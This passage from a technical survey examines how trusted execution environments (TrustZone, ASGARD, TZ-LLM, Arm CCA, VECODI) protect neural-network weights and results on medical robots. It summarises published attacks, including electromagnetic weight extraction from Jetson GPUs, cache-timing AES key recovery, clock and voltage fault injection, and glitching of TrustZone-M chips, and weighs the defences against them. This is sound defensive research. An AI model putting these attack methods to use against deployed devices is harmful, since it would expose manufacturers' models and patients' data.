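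*SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to divide inference software between TrustZone's secure and normal worlds. It started from ARM NN, a framework of 232,000 lines, and put only the code that handles unencrypted data into the secure world, which added about 1,000 lines to the trusted computing base. The rest of the framework and the GPU driver stayed in the normal world and had access only to encrypted data. On a HiKey 960 board, networks took three to five times as long to run as on the unprotected GPU.

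SecDeep protected the user's data and stopped malware from altering the neural network, but it was not designed to keep the weights secret. The GPU's driver was partly closed-source, so the team had to simulate secure access to the GPU. The encryption also gave equal values the same encrypted form, which could reveal outlines in a patient's images.

### ASGARD: a virtual machine with its own NPU

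*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the neural network and the manufacturer's unmodified accelerator driver in a protected virtual machine. The protection comes mainly from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. ASGARD extends the pKVM hypervisor, which has two parts. A small trusted part has more privileges than Linux and keeps the virtual machines isolated. A larger part runs inside Linux and allocates memory and processor time, but cannot read a protected machine's memory.

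The trusted part controls the tables that determine which memory Linux and each virtual machine can reach. It also controls the IOMMUs, hardware units that apply similar limits to devices. Without them, malware could use a network card or another device to copy the weights out of memory. The trusted part takes control of these units during secure boot, before malware can run.

When the protected machine requests the NPU, the trusted part gives the machine sole access to the NPU's controls and lets the NPU, but no other device, access the machine's memory. When the machine releases the NPU, the trusted part resets it so that no weights remain inside. Acquiring or releasing the NPU takes less than 0.04 ms.

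ASGARD also provides attestation and sealing, so a manufacturer could send a neural network to a robot much as with SGX. But Linux can take back the memory or the NPU at any time, which stops inference. The trusted part wipes the memory before Linux gets it back, so the weights stay secret.

Moon and colleagues worked to limit the trusted code. The trusted part of pKVM had about 12,000 lines, and their IOMMU driver added 2,000. They left power and clock management to Linux, which avoided adding up to 13,000 more lines. They also removed unneeded features, such as networking and debugging, from the virtual machine's own Linux, reducing its image from 28 MB to 17.4 MB. The image still contains Rockchip's closed-source software, so a flaw there could expose the weights.

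Most of the delay comes from exits, when the processor leaves the protected machine and returns to the main Linux system. When the NPU reaches an operation in the network that it does not support, it sends an interrupt so that the processor can take over. The main Linux system receives this interrupt first and passes it to the protected machine. This route takes 3.7 times as long as delivering the interrupt to an ordinary driver.

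ASGARD reduces the number of exits by reordering operations. If several unsupported operations do not depend on each other's results, the processor runs them together after a single interrupt. The table compares each network's running time with and without protection.

| Network | Exits in original order | Exits after reordering | Added time in original order | Added time after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
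| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.5% | −1.4% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.2% | 6.1% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.9% | 3.3% |

The first two networks classify images, the two SSD networks locate objects in them, and the last two process text. SSD-MobileNetV1 ran slightly faster with protection than without it, probably because the unprotected version kept the original order. The text networks finish in about 3 ms or less, so each exit increases their running time by a larger percentage.

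The tests used an RK3588S chip and 224-by-224-pixel images. In a separate test of MobileNetV1 that included acquiring and releasing the NPU, ASGARD's protection added 2.0% to the running time. ShadowNet, which scrambles the weights and sends much of the calculation to an accelerator outside the TEE, took 4.3 times as long as ASGARD in that test.

ASGARD defends only against malicious software and, like basic TrustZone, leaves memory unencrypted. It also relies on TrustZone's secure world, whose privileged software can access the protected machine's memory.

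Malware in Linux could also use its control of interrupts to send a false one, making the protected machine continue before the NPU has finished. Moon and colleagues consider this mainly as a way to steal weights and think a complete theft would be difficult. On a robot, however, the more immediate danger is that the network would work from incomplete results and mislabel tissue. Moon's team suggests having the hypervisor check that interrupts are genuine, but their prototype does not do this.

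### TZ-LLM: a language model in TrustZone

Wang and colleagues kept the model in TrustZone's secure world and moved only a small part of the NPU driver there. They worked with language models, which are much larger than most vision networks. Llama-3-8B takes about 8 GB with one-byte weights. Reserving that much secure memory permanently would leave a phone or small board short of memory for other programs.

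A simple protected design would instead reserve the memory and load the model for each request. On an Orange Pi 5 Plus board with an RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory, this setup takes 11.6 seconds for Llama-3-8B. Starting the inference software takes 2.3 seconds, clearing a large enough block of memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights takes 0.9 seconds. Reading the weights from storage takes most of the remaining time. Without the NPU, the processor then takes 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, so the user waits almost three minutes for the first token.

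TZ-LLM shortens this wait by overlapping the steps. A language model uses its weights in a known order, so the system can prepare later layers while it calculates earlier ones. For example, while the NPU works on the first layer, the processor can decrypt the second and the storage drive can read the third. If several tasks need the processor at once, TZ-LLM puts calculation first, then prepares the weights the model will need soonest. It also saves a copy of the inference software after it has started up, so that later starts don't have to repeat the whole process.

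TrustZone's memory controller can protect only a few regions, and each must be contiguous. TZ-LLM therefore grows and shrinks its region at one end. Linux moves its own data out of the adjacent memory and loads encrypted weights there. The secure world then extends its protection over that memory and decrypts the weights in place. After a request, the secure world wipes and releases the last layers first, so the first layers can stay in memory and the next request can start quickly.

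The NPU has to switch between the secure and normal worlds because ordinary programs use it too. Moving the whole driver's control of the NPU from one world to the other would take 32 ms, so TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management to the Linux driver and runs protected jobs through a secure driver of about 1,000 lines.

1. The secure driver prepares the job and places an empty stand-in for it in Linux's queue.
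2. When the stand-in reaches the front of the queue, Linux calls the secure driver.
3. The secure driver blocks Linux's access to the NPU's controls and redirects the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
4. It waits for any ordinary job to finish, then lets the NPU reach the protected model's memory.
5. It checks that the job is the next one due, runs it and returns the NPU to Linux.

Step 4 must come after step 3. Otherwise, malware could start its own job just before the NPU gained access to the weights, and that job could copy them. The check in step 5 stops Linux from repeating or reordering protected jobs.

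Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on conversations, summaries and tasks carried out on a phone's screen. The table compares TZ-LLM with three other ways of running the same models.

| Compared with | Delay before the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple protected design on the processor | 76% to 91% shorter | 1% to 23% faster |
| Unprotected run that loads weights from storage | 5% to 28% longer | 1% to 5% slower |
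| Unprotected run with weights already in memory | 8% to 21% longer for summaries and phone tasks, with an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for conversations | 1% to 5% slower |

Conversations had the greatest delay because their prompts were short, which left little computation to run while the model loaded. A surgical robot with a voice assistant could avoid most of this delay by keeping the model in memory throughout an operation. This would also avoid repeatedly moving Linux's data, which slowed other programs by up to 6.7% in a test that kept reloading the model. On a robot, those programs might include the control software.

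Like ASGARD, TZ-LLM does not protect against physical attacks or prevent malware from stopping inference. Linux can also observe the size of each block of weights and the length of each NPU job, which may reveal the model's structure.

TZ-LLM's driver is far smaller than ASGARD's, but its inference software runs in the secure world, alongside the code that may hold a robot's most important keys. An attacker who exploited a flaw in that software would still have to break the trusted operating system to reach those keys. ASGARD keeps more code inside its virtual machine, but that code has no special access to the secure world. For a robot that stores its update keys in TrustZone, ASGARD seems the safer choice.

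### A 25 ms network in a 33 ms frame

Suppose a segmentation network takes 25 ms per frame on an unprotected accelerator and the camera delivers a frame every 33 ms. Protection can then add at most 8 ms, or 32%. The table applies the measured overheads to this network. These are extrapolations because none of these teams tested a surgical network.

| Design | Measured overhead | Estimated time | Fits in 33 ms? |
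|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Up to 3.5% for vision networks | Up to 25.9 ms | Yes |
| TZ-LLM, weights already in memory | NPU sharing takes up to 5.7% of token-generation time | Up to 26.5 ms | Yes |
| SecDeep | 3 to 5 times as long | 75 to 125 ms | No |
| ShadowNet | 4.4 times as long | 110 ms | No |
| Whole NPU driver handed over once per frame | 32 ms | 57 ms | No |

ASGARD's figure is the more relevant of the two that fit because it comes from protected vision networks, whereas TZ-LLM's comes from language models, which divide their work into NPU jobs differently. In another test, Wang and colleagues ran two unprotected vision networks, YOLOv5 and MobileNet, alongside a protected language model. Switching worlds slowed the vision networks by up to 3.8% more than sharing the NPU within Linux did. But sharing the NPU within Linux also slowed them, so a robot that ran a voice assistant and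 a 25 ms vision network on one NPU could still miss frames.

Loading the weights for every frame would also be risky. The Orange Pi reads about 2 GB per second from storage, so ResNet-50's 26 MB of one-byte weights would take about 13 ms to load. If loading and computation did not overlap, a network with that many weights and a 25 ms compute time would need about 38 ms per frame.

ASGARD's estimate leaves 7 ms to spare, but passing pictures and results between Linux and the virtual machine would use some of that time, and the tests did not count it. Full high-definition frames are also far larger than the test pictures. Moon and colleagues fixed the clock speeds, kept the virtual machine on one processor core and reported averages, so a robot maker would need to measure the slowest frames on a busy system.

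### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm designed its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) to remove several of TrustZone's limits. CCA adds a realm world and a root world to the normal and secure worlds. The realm world contains protected virtual machines, called realms, and the root world contains the small program that controls the boundaries between worlds. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains that a table records which world owns each page of memory. The hardware checks this table on every access, including those by devices.

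Memory pages can move between worlds at runtime, so a realm does not need a fixed block of memory. The secure world cannot read a realm, which removes one of ASGARD's weaknesses. CCA also supports attestation and encrypts realm memory. As with SGX, the main operating system controls whether a realm runs.

A realm, like a TDX virtual machine, contains a full operating system whose flaws could expose the weights. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that inspects a realm from outside. In tests on Arm's simulator, it detected hidden processes planted by a real piece of malware.

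The evaluations of on-device models also used simulators. In a preliminary test in *GuaranTEE* (2024), a 16 MB MobileNet needed about 362 million processor instructions per image inside a realm. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models of 9 to 1,169 MB, including ResNet18 and a small chat model. Each ran entirely inside a realm with 300 to 3,650 MB of memory, far more than TrustZone usually offers.

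The realms executed 17% to 22% more instructions than ordinary virtual machines. Passing data in and out took 31% to 133% more instructions, but was only a small part of the work. If running time also rose by 17% to 22%, a 25 ms network would take 29 to 31 ms and still fit in a frame. But Abdollahi and colleagues warn that instruction counts do not predict the overhead on real hardware, because the simulator does not accurately reproduce caches and memory delays. Their tests also used only the main processor, which might be too slow to run the network in 25 ms even without a realm.

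They also measured how well a realm hides which pictures a network was trained on. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, hiding the whole network so that an attacker could see only its answers reduced the attacker's success rate from 91.9% to 85.8%. The average reduction across two networks and three sets of pictures was 8.3 percentage points. A hospital whose patients' scans helped to train a network should therefore not rely on a realm to hide that those scans were used.

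In June 2025, *OpenCCA* (2025) reported that no publicly available Arm processor supported Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), so researchers had little choice but to use simulators. Some teams estimate speed by running their software on an older board, with dummy operations in place of the missing CCA functions. *CAEC* (2025) describes language-model inference that the researchers checked on a simulator and timed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ board, which lacks CCA.

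The first chips with Arm CCA may not suit a robot's embedded computer. *How Fujitsu implemented confidential computing on FUJITSU-MONAKA with Arm CCA* (Meunier, 2025) describes a planned 144-core server processor that supports CCA. Fujitsu developed its software on simulators before the chip was available.

CCA needs a further extension to cover accelerators. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that CCA's basic protection covers the main processor but not the memory of a separate GPU. Mordaunt describes an extension that lets a realm check a GPU's identity and software before giving it access to protected memory. In July 2026, developers were still adding support for this extension to Linux.

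### NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX boards

NVIDIA sells Jetson boards for robots and IGX boards for medical and industrial equipment, so they are more likely candidates for a surgical robot than a phone-class Rockchip board. For Jetson Orin, NVIDIA documents secure boot, disk encryption and support for OP-TEE in TrustZone's secure world. A manufacturer could use these features to encrypt a stored network and keep the decryption key away from Linux.

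On Jetson Orin, malware with full control of Linux could read a network's decrypted weights while the network runs, because the GPU's driver is part of the normal Linux system. NVIDIA offers a protected mode on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, but it does not appear to document an equivalent for Jetson Orin's built-in GPU. IGX Orin uses the same family of chips, so its built-in GPU probably has the same gap.

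A design like ASGARD might close this gap. According to Moon and colleagues, moving ASGARD to another chip mainly requires control of the IOMMU and a reliable way to reset the accelerator. A robot maker would probably need NVIDIA's help with both, and would still have to consider the radio signals that a GPU emits.

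## Leaks from TrustZone processors and edge GPUs

The weak electromagnetic signal a GPU emits as it calculates can reveal a neural network's weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Both ran EfficientNet-B0 outside a TEE. This public image-recognition network has about 5.3 million weights, which the team set to random values for the test.

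The attacker in this study has the board on a bench, with its heatsink off and a probe near the chip, but cannot exploit any software flaw. The attacker also knows the network's structure and inputs, and has an identical board to practise on.

### Reading weights from a GPU's emissions

A convolution multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which the GPU keeps in a register. Each new total flips some of the register's bits, and the signal gets stronger as more bits flip. The attacker guesses a weight, calculates how many bits would flip for each input, and compares these predictions with the recorded signals, which the correct guess should match best.

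Suppose the register starts at zero and the weight is 3. An input of 3 gives 9, which is 1001 in binary, so two bits flip. An input of 5 gives 15, or 1111, so four bits flip. If the weight were 5, the same inputs would give 15 and 25 (11001), flipping four and three bits. A stronger signal for the input of 5 therefore points to a weight of 3. On a real GPU, hundreds of calculations run at once and blur the difference, so the attacker needs a huge number of recordings.

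| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Approximate share of the network | 0.2% | 0.006% |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

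One machine would take about 60 years to analyse the whole network at six minutes per weight, and 60 machines would take a year. Horvath and colleagues could not afford this but thought that a well-funded company or a state could. Eight-bit networks are harder to attack beyond the first layer because the GPU adds four products before it stores a total, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Inputs that make three of the products zero would avoid this, but the team did not test that in deeper layers.

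The recovered layers are probably also the least valuable ones, since a rival could get similar first layers from a public network.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient attack on the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the circuits that larger networks normally use for matrix multiplication. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network, using about 100,000 recordings per weight on average, whereas *BarraCUDA* had needed about 300,000 on the same board. It needed fewer recordings because it modelled a whole group of GPU threads that use the same weight at the same moment. For one weight, combining three such moments from each recording cut the number needed to just over 10,000.

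*Kraken* also points out that an attacker may not need every weight. Many developers adapt a public network with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. If a manufacturer trained 53,000 weights of its own, equivalent to 1% of EfficientNet-B0, 60 machines could analyse them in less than four days at *BarraCUDA*'s rate.

The same team also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, with a sheet of glass in between, while the GPU ran a small language model. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and wanted the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates in three tests. They consider this proof that the signal carries that far, but not yet a practical attack.

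Patients' images can leak too. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes attacks on FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) that reconstructed a network's input image from power use, without access to the weights. An attacker would need measuring equipment in place during an operation to obtain surgical images this way.

### Why isolation does not remove the signal

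A GPU inside a TEE still has to multiply the real weights, and its registers flip the same bits whether or not other software can read them. Memory encryption does not help either, because the chip decrypts the weights before using them.

A TEE could make the attack harder by hiding the inputs, but when a robot's camera frames reach the TEE through Linux, someone with administrator rights can record or replace them. If the camera were connected directly to the secure world, the attacker could only hold pictures in front of the lens and would not know the exact pixel values.

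NVIDIA acknowledged *BarraCUDA*'s findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. As with the attacks on SGX's memory bus, this advice does not help a manufacturer when someone else owns the robot.

### Caches shared between the two worlds

Neural networks are awkward to steal through side channels because they are large. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast them with cryptographic keys, which are short and have a fixed length. A manufacturer that encrypts its network therefore gives attackers a much smaller target, the decryption key.

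On a TrustZone processor, that key would probably be in the secure world, which shares its caches with Linux. Malware in Linux can therefore use the same cache-timing attack as on SGX, which shows where protected code displaced the malware's data. The attack can reveal a key if the encryption software uses lookup tables, as many older AES implementations do.

AES first reads the table at a position calculated by XORing a key byte with a data byte, which gives 1 wherever their bits differ. A typical cache line holds 16 table entries, so the attacker learns only the first four bits of the position. If the data byte begins with 0011 and the position with 0101, the key byte begins with 0110. The attacker can get half of each key byte this way, or 64 bits of a 128-bit key, and can work out the rest from later steps of the cipher.

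In *TruSpy*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2016) recovered a full AES key from the secure world through the cache, once with control of the operating system and once with an ordinary Android app that had no special permissions. However, they attacked an old version of the OpenSSL library, and Cerdeira lists the secure world as one they had developed themselves.

*ARMageddon* (2015) describes a more limited attack on commercial phones. The researchers could tell from the cache whether a protected program on an Alcatel phone had received a valid key, but they did not recover the key. The attack also worked on the Samsung Galaxy S6 when they measured the cache repeatedly while the protected program was running, even though the phone emptied its cache at every world switch.

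Another shared component is the branch predictor, which guesses where a program will jump next. Cerdeira describes an attack that used it to recover a 256-bit private key from Qualcomm's key store on an LG Nexus 5X.

ARM processors still share caches between TrustZone's normal and secure worlds, so current chips remain exposed in principle. But ARM's version 8 architecture includes optional AES instructions that don't use lookup tables, and software that uses these instructions is safe from *TruSpy*'s method. Other protected code can still leak a secret if its memory accesses depend on it.

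### Faults from frequency and voltage control

Linux adjusts a processor's frequency and voltage to save energy. *CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) used these controls to cause errors inside TrustZone on a Nexus 6 phone.

A signal has to travel through a circuit and settle between two ticks of the clock, before the next part stores it. At the phone's top advertised speed of 2.65 GHz, a cycle lasts 0.377 nanoseconds, so a signal that needs 0.35 nanoseconds arrives in time. At 3 GHz, the cycle lasts only 0.333 nanoseconds, so the same signal arrives too late and the circuit stores the old value. Lowering the voltage has a similar effect because it slows the signal.

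Each core on the Nexus 6 has its own clock, so malware on one core can overclock another core that is running protected code. One attack extracted an AES key from the secure world this way. A second made the secure world accept a program that the attackers had signed themselves. On a robot, such a program could probably read the model key and much else, because all protected code shares one secure world. Both attacks required control of the Linux kernel but no physical access. VoltJockey, published in 2019, achieved similar results by changing the voltage instead of the frequency.

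The chip and phone makers reproduced the fault within three weeks and were working on mitigations in 2017. It is unclear whether current chips are exposed, because that depends on whether the hardware or its firmware rejects unsafe settings. There seem to be no published tests of these attacks on a Jetson.

The newer designs for protected accelerators deserve such a test because ASGARD and TZ-LLM both leave power management to Linux. If the chip accepted unsafe power settings, malware might make a protected network produce wrong results without reading its memory.

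Linux can also cause faults through memory. In a Rowhammer attack, software reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Cerdeira describes one that corrupted an RSA key just inside the secure world's memory, and the faulty signature revealed the private key. Leaving the memory at the boundary unused prevents this.

### Ordinary bugs in trusted software

Most known flaws in TrustZone systems are ordinary programming mistakes. Cerdeira and collaborators collected 207 reports covering 2013 to mid-2018, of which 124 were in the public CVE database. Of those 124, 53 (43%) were critical, compared with 15% of the Linux flaws reported in the same period. NVIDIA's trusted operating system had ten entries, five of them severe and none critical. Qualcomm's had 92, 52 of them critical, but Cerdeira warns that Qualcomm may have reported its flaws more diligently.

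The researchers sorted 187 implementation flaws by cause.

| Cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty checks on inputs and outputs | 121 | 65% |
| Code that does not do what its designers intended | 51 | 27% |
| Programs that interfere with each other | 11 | 6% |
| Software side channels | 4 | 2% |

Faulty checks are a particular concern for neural networks because inference software has to read complicated model files and images from the normal world. Of the 121 flaws of this type, 62 were in protected programs and 52 were in trusted kernels.

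Attackers could also combine flaws, as one researcher did to go from an ordinary Android app to full control of the trusted kernel on phones with Qualcomm's system. Some phones remained vulnerable even after a flaw was fixed, because they still accepted older, correctly signed versions of the protected program. A robot maker would have to make its secure world reject old versions.

The trusted systems also lacked defences that ordinary operating systems have had for years. For example, none fully randomised the memory addresses of its programs, a measure that makes many flaws harder to exploit. These findings are from 2018, so they do not describe current versions.

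The table understates side channels, because researchers usually publish hardware leaks as papers rather than bug reports. Even so, software flaws look like the greater practical risk from malware, because a single flaw can expose the whole network at once, without millions of measurements.

An attacker with the robot on a bench can read the weights from basic TrustZone's unencrypted memory, which is easier than measuring emissions. Electromagnetic attacks matter more once a manufacturer has encrypted the memory and fixed the software. They are also harder to prevent after a robot has been sold, since an update cannot stop a chip from emitting a signal.

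### Defences and their cost

Constant-time code performs the same operations and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. The developers of OP-TEE used it to close a timing leak in their cryptographic library. It is also practical for a large network, because convolutions already follow a fixed pattern. The main drawback is that the code can't save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used the timing of such skips to predict a network's output.

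Cache partitioning gives each world its own part of the cache, so malware can no longer see what the protected code displaces. *ARMageddon* warns that partitioning slows programs down and that processors support only a limited number of partitions, but gives no measurements. A robot might need only two partitions, so the slowdown is probably the bigger concern.

Defences against electromagnetic measurement are less promising, and neither *BarraCUDA* nor *Kraken* measured their overhead. Metal shielding would block the signal from reaching an antenna across the room, but someone who has opened the robot can remove the shielding. Noise from other work on the GPU may not help much. In *BarraCUDA*, processing 16 images at once instead of one made the GPU run 14 times as many threads, but raised the number of recordings needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000.

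Shuffling the order of the multiplications would make it harder to tell which weight a signal belongs to. But GPU libraries get much of their speed from a carefully fixed order, so shuffling could slow a large network considerably.

Masking splits each weight into random parts that the GPU processes separately. A weight of 5 might become 12 and −7 for one frame, and 3 and 2 for the next. The products still add up correctly, but the GPU must do at least twice as many multiplications. If running time also doubled, a network that takes 25 ms per frame would take 50 ms and miss the 33 ms limit. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a review that found masking too demanding for microcontrollers. *Kraken* adds that attackers can defeat masking in cryptographic software by combining several moments from each recording, much as its own attack does.

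*BarraCUDA* suggests a defence with less overhead for 16-bit networks. The running total could start from the layer's bias, a constant that the GPU normally adds at the end. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together. If each had about 35,000 possible values, finding the first weight in each small grid would take about five months on one machine instead of six minutes. The remaining weights in the grid would then be as easy to find as before. The defence does not work for 8-bit networks, which store the bias in a different format.

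For a large network, detecting that someone has opened the case may be more practical. Cerdeira notes that some security chips can detect tampering. A robot could use one to erase its model key, so that an attacker with a probe would have no working network to measure. This would not slow inference, but the manufacturer would have to restore the key after every repair that opens the case.

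## Verified inference on microcontrollers

Medical robots also contain microcontrollers, which are single chips that combine a small processor, memory and connections to sensors or motors. Joint controllers, sensor heads and wearable or implanted devices use them, as do the Raven II's USB boards. Microcontrollers have between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes of memory, and often no full operating system.

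These chips matter for security because they can handle a measurement before any Linux computer does. Shen and colleagues proposed signing every reading at the sensor. A microcontroller that also ran a small neural network could sign the network's result, so malware on the control computer could not change it unnoticed. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, tested on a general-purpose development board, not a medical device.

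### Memory divided by address

VECODI uses TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for ARM's Cortex-M microcontrollers. *SMARM+* (2026) cites an estimate of over 22 billion devices with Cortex-M chips, though only newer designs include TrustZone-M.

In TrustZone-M, the memory address of code or data determines whether it belongs to the secure or normal world. Two hardware units map addresses to worlds. The chip maker fixes the rules of one, which on most chips checks a single bit of the address, according to *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023). On those chips, for example, the hexadecimal address 20000000 is in the normal world and 30000000 is in the secure world. Secure software configures the other unit, the Security Attribution Unit, which can define up to eight regions. If the units give different results, the stricter one applies.

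On larger ARM processors, a request to the secure world goes through a Linux driver and the secure monitor. A microcontroller program can instead call the secure world directly, almost like any other function. The call must arrive at a fixed entry point that starts with a special instruction, because the hardware blocks jumps to other secure addresses. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) notes that secure code can also call normal code directly. Switching worlds therefore takes only a few extra instructions, plus the time to clear any secrets from the processor's registers, which makes frequent, short requests practical.

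The two worlds still share one processor core and its interrupts, although secure software chooses which world handles each interrupt. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) notes that these chips have no virtual memory, so they cannot run a hypervisor like ASGARD's. *SMARM+* warns that configuration mistakes, badly assigned devices and weak key storage have led to practical attacks on TrustZone-M systems.

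### A third environment for the network

Kiri and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all software in the normal world, intercepts the device's messages and can copy its flash memory. The attacker wants to steal the neural network or pass off a false result as genuine. Their threat model excludes side channels, fault attacks, hardware modification and denial of service.

VECODI keeps the network in the normal world's memory and changes the status of that memory when needed. The test network takes up 76 KB, too much for the board's 64 KB of secure RAM. Running the whole network in the secure world would also put the inference library alongside the device's keys, where one bug could expose them all.

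1. The manufacturer stores the program and network in ordinary flash memory, with the private weights encrypted. The secure world holds the decryption key and a hash of the program and network.
2. At the start of a session, the secure world checks the hash, marks the program and network as secure, and decrypts the private weights into RAM.
3. A user, such as the robot's control computer, sends a signed request for one inference. The secure world checks the signature, checks that the request is new, and checks that the user has not exceeded the manufacturer's limit.
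4. The secure world turns off interrupts, marks the program and network as normal and starts the program.
5. The program reads the sensor and runs the network. No other program can run in the meantime, because the chip has only one core.
6. The secure world wipes the program's working memory, marks the program and network as secure again, and turns interrupts back on.

VECODI never runs the inference program with the secure world's privileges, so a bug in the program cannot expose the device's keys. It needs 1,523 lines of secure code, compared with 34,865 for a version that runs everything in the secure world. The secure code stays the same when the manufacturer changes the neural network.

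The limit on inferences makes it harder to train a copy of the network on its outputs. But the network would stop if it reached the limit during an operation, so a manufacturer would have to set the limit high.

The team tried reading the private weights, changing the program, replaying an old request, exceeding the limit and falsifying the network's identity. The board blocked all five attempts. However, decrypted weights can stay in RAM if the board resets during a session. Kiri and colleagues suggest clearing the memory at every start.

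### How a remote party checks a result

After each inference, the secure world uses a key unique to the device to sign a record of the program, the network's identifier, the program's settings, the result and a counter. The remote party checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the record with the expected values. If malware changes the result, the signature no longer matches. The counter is wrong if the malware sends an old record, and the identifier is wrong if it sends a record from another network.

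The signed program includes the code that reads the sensor, and nothing can interrupt it between the reading and the result. The record therefore omits the sensor data, and a remote party can check a result without seeing the patient's image.

The proof shows that the program read its sensor port, but not what was connected to the port. Someone who replaced the camera with a device that played a recording would still get valid proofs. The manufacturer's program also has to make sure the sensor is set up correctly, since malware could have changed its settings beforehand.

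### Time, memory and energy

The board has an ARM Cortex-M33 processor running at 110 MHz. The test network was a small ResNet that classifies images.

| Operation | Time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise a user | 457 ms | When the user or limit changes |
| Prepare the network | 77 ms | Once per session |
| Run one inference | 1,162 ms | For every result |
| Sign the proof | 230 ms | For every result |
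| Remove the network | 3 ms | Once per session |

VECODI added 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, to each inference compared with a version that also authenticated requests and would have needed the same signature on each result. An unprotected network would need neither step. Signing a result takes about 20% as long as the inference, and checking a request may take several hundred milliseconds more, since authorising a user took 457 ms and probably consists mostly of one such check.

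Kiri and colleagues did not measure energy use. It probably rises roughly in line with running time, so signing every result could noticeably shorten a wearable device's battery life. Kiri and colleagues suggest replacing the public-key signatures with faster shared-key methods, but then anyone who can check a proof could also forge one.

A signed result every 1.4 seconds is far too slow for motion control. Because interrupts stay off during inference, a 1 kHz joint loop on the same chip would miss more than 1,100 cycles each time. The chip's clock could also fall behind. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that real-time operating systems rely on a regular timer interrupt to schedule tasks and enforce deadlines. VECODI therefore suits a separate sensor chip that does a slow task, such as checking a patient's heart signal for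 abnormalities.

Only very small networks fit on the board, which has 512 KB of flash memory and 256 KB of RAM, of which the normal world gets 192 KB. The test network has roughly 76,000 one-byte weights. SqueezeNet, the smallest network in the InferONNX tests, would need about 1.2 MB at one byte per weight, more than twice the board's flash memory. ResNet-50 would need about 50 times the board's flash memory, too much even for a microcontroller with a few megabytes.

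In the tests, VECODI encrypted only the last three layers, which took up about 39 KB, and left the others readable. Zhang and colleagues defeated this kind of partial protection by starting from a public network. VECODI can also encrypt the whole network, which seems the better choice at this size. The weights would take up 76 KB of the normal world's RAM and leave 116 KB for everything else. An extrapolation from the team's measurements suggests that preparing the network would take about 140 ms instead of 77 ms.

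### Breaking TrustZone-M with voltage glitches

VECODI's design covers an attacker who can copy the flash memory, but not one who disturbs the power supply. Saß and colleagues did this to four families of TrustZone-M chips, including the STM32L5 family that VECODI was tested on.

An attacker needs physical access to attach wires to the chip's power supply and remove the capacitors that smooth it. A voltage drop lasting a fraction of a microsecond can then make the processor skip an instruction. If it skips the instructions that turn on memory protection at startup, ordinary software can read the secure world's memory.

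Two of the families, both made by NXP, defend against this by having the software write an important security setting to two separate registers. The hardware detects any difference between them, so it would catch a single glitch that skipped one of the writes. Saß and colleagues built equipment that could inject several precisely timed glitches during one startup, and they needed four for the NXP chips.

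Testing every combination of timings would take too long, so the researchers searched for the timing of each glitch separately and then combined them. An attacker can run this search on an identical practice chip, because most products use the manufacturer's published startup code. The search took about eight hours for each NXP family. After that, about three in a million attempts succeeded on one NXP chip, or roughly one success every half day.

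The search on the STM32L5 took 47 hours, after which 0.34% of attempts succeeded. If attempts ran as fast as on the NXP chip, one would succeed in less than a minute on average. VECODI's board might be somewhat harder to attack because it runs at 110 MHz. The chip's low-voltage detector can interfere with the attack, and disabling it requires a clock speed of 32 MHz or less, so an attacker would need another glitch to keep the clock that slow.

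On a VECODI device, a successful attack would probably expose both the model key and the signing key. The attacker could use the model key to copy the network, so one compromised device is enough to steal it. The signing key would let the attacker sign false results that passed every check, but only for that device.

Saß and colleagues recommend a short random delay before each important instruction, which a manufacturer can add in a software update. They calculate that delays of zero to nine clock cycles before two such instructions would make an attack 100 times less likely to succeed. The STM32L5 attack needs three glitches, so the same delays might make it 1,000 times less likely to succeed. At the NXP chip's rate of attempts, an attacker would still succeed about once every 11 hours, so a robot maker would need longer delays or a chip with physical protection. O'Flynn and Dewar (2019),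 in *On-Device Power Analysis Across Hardware*, mention ARM's Cortex-M35P as a processor designed with such protection.

### Side channels that need only software

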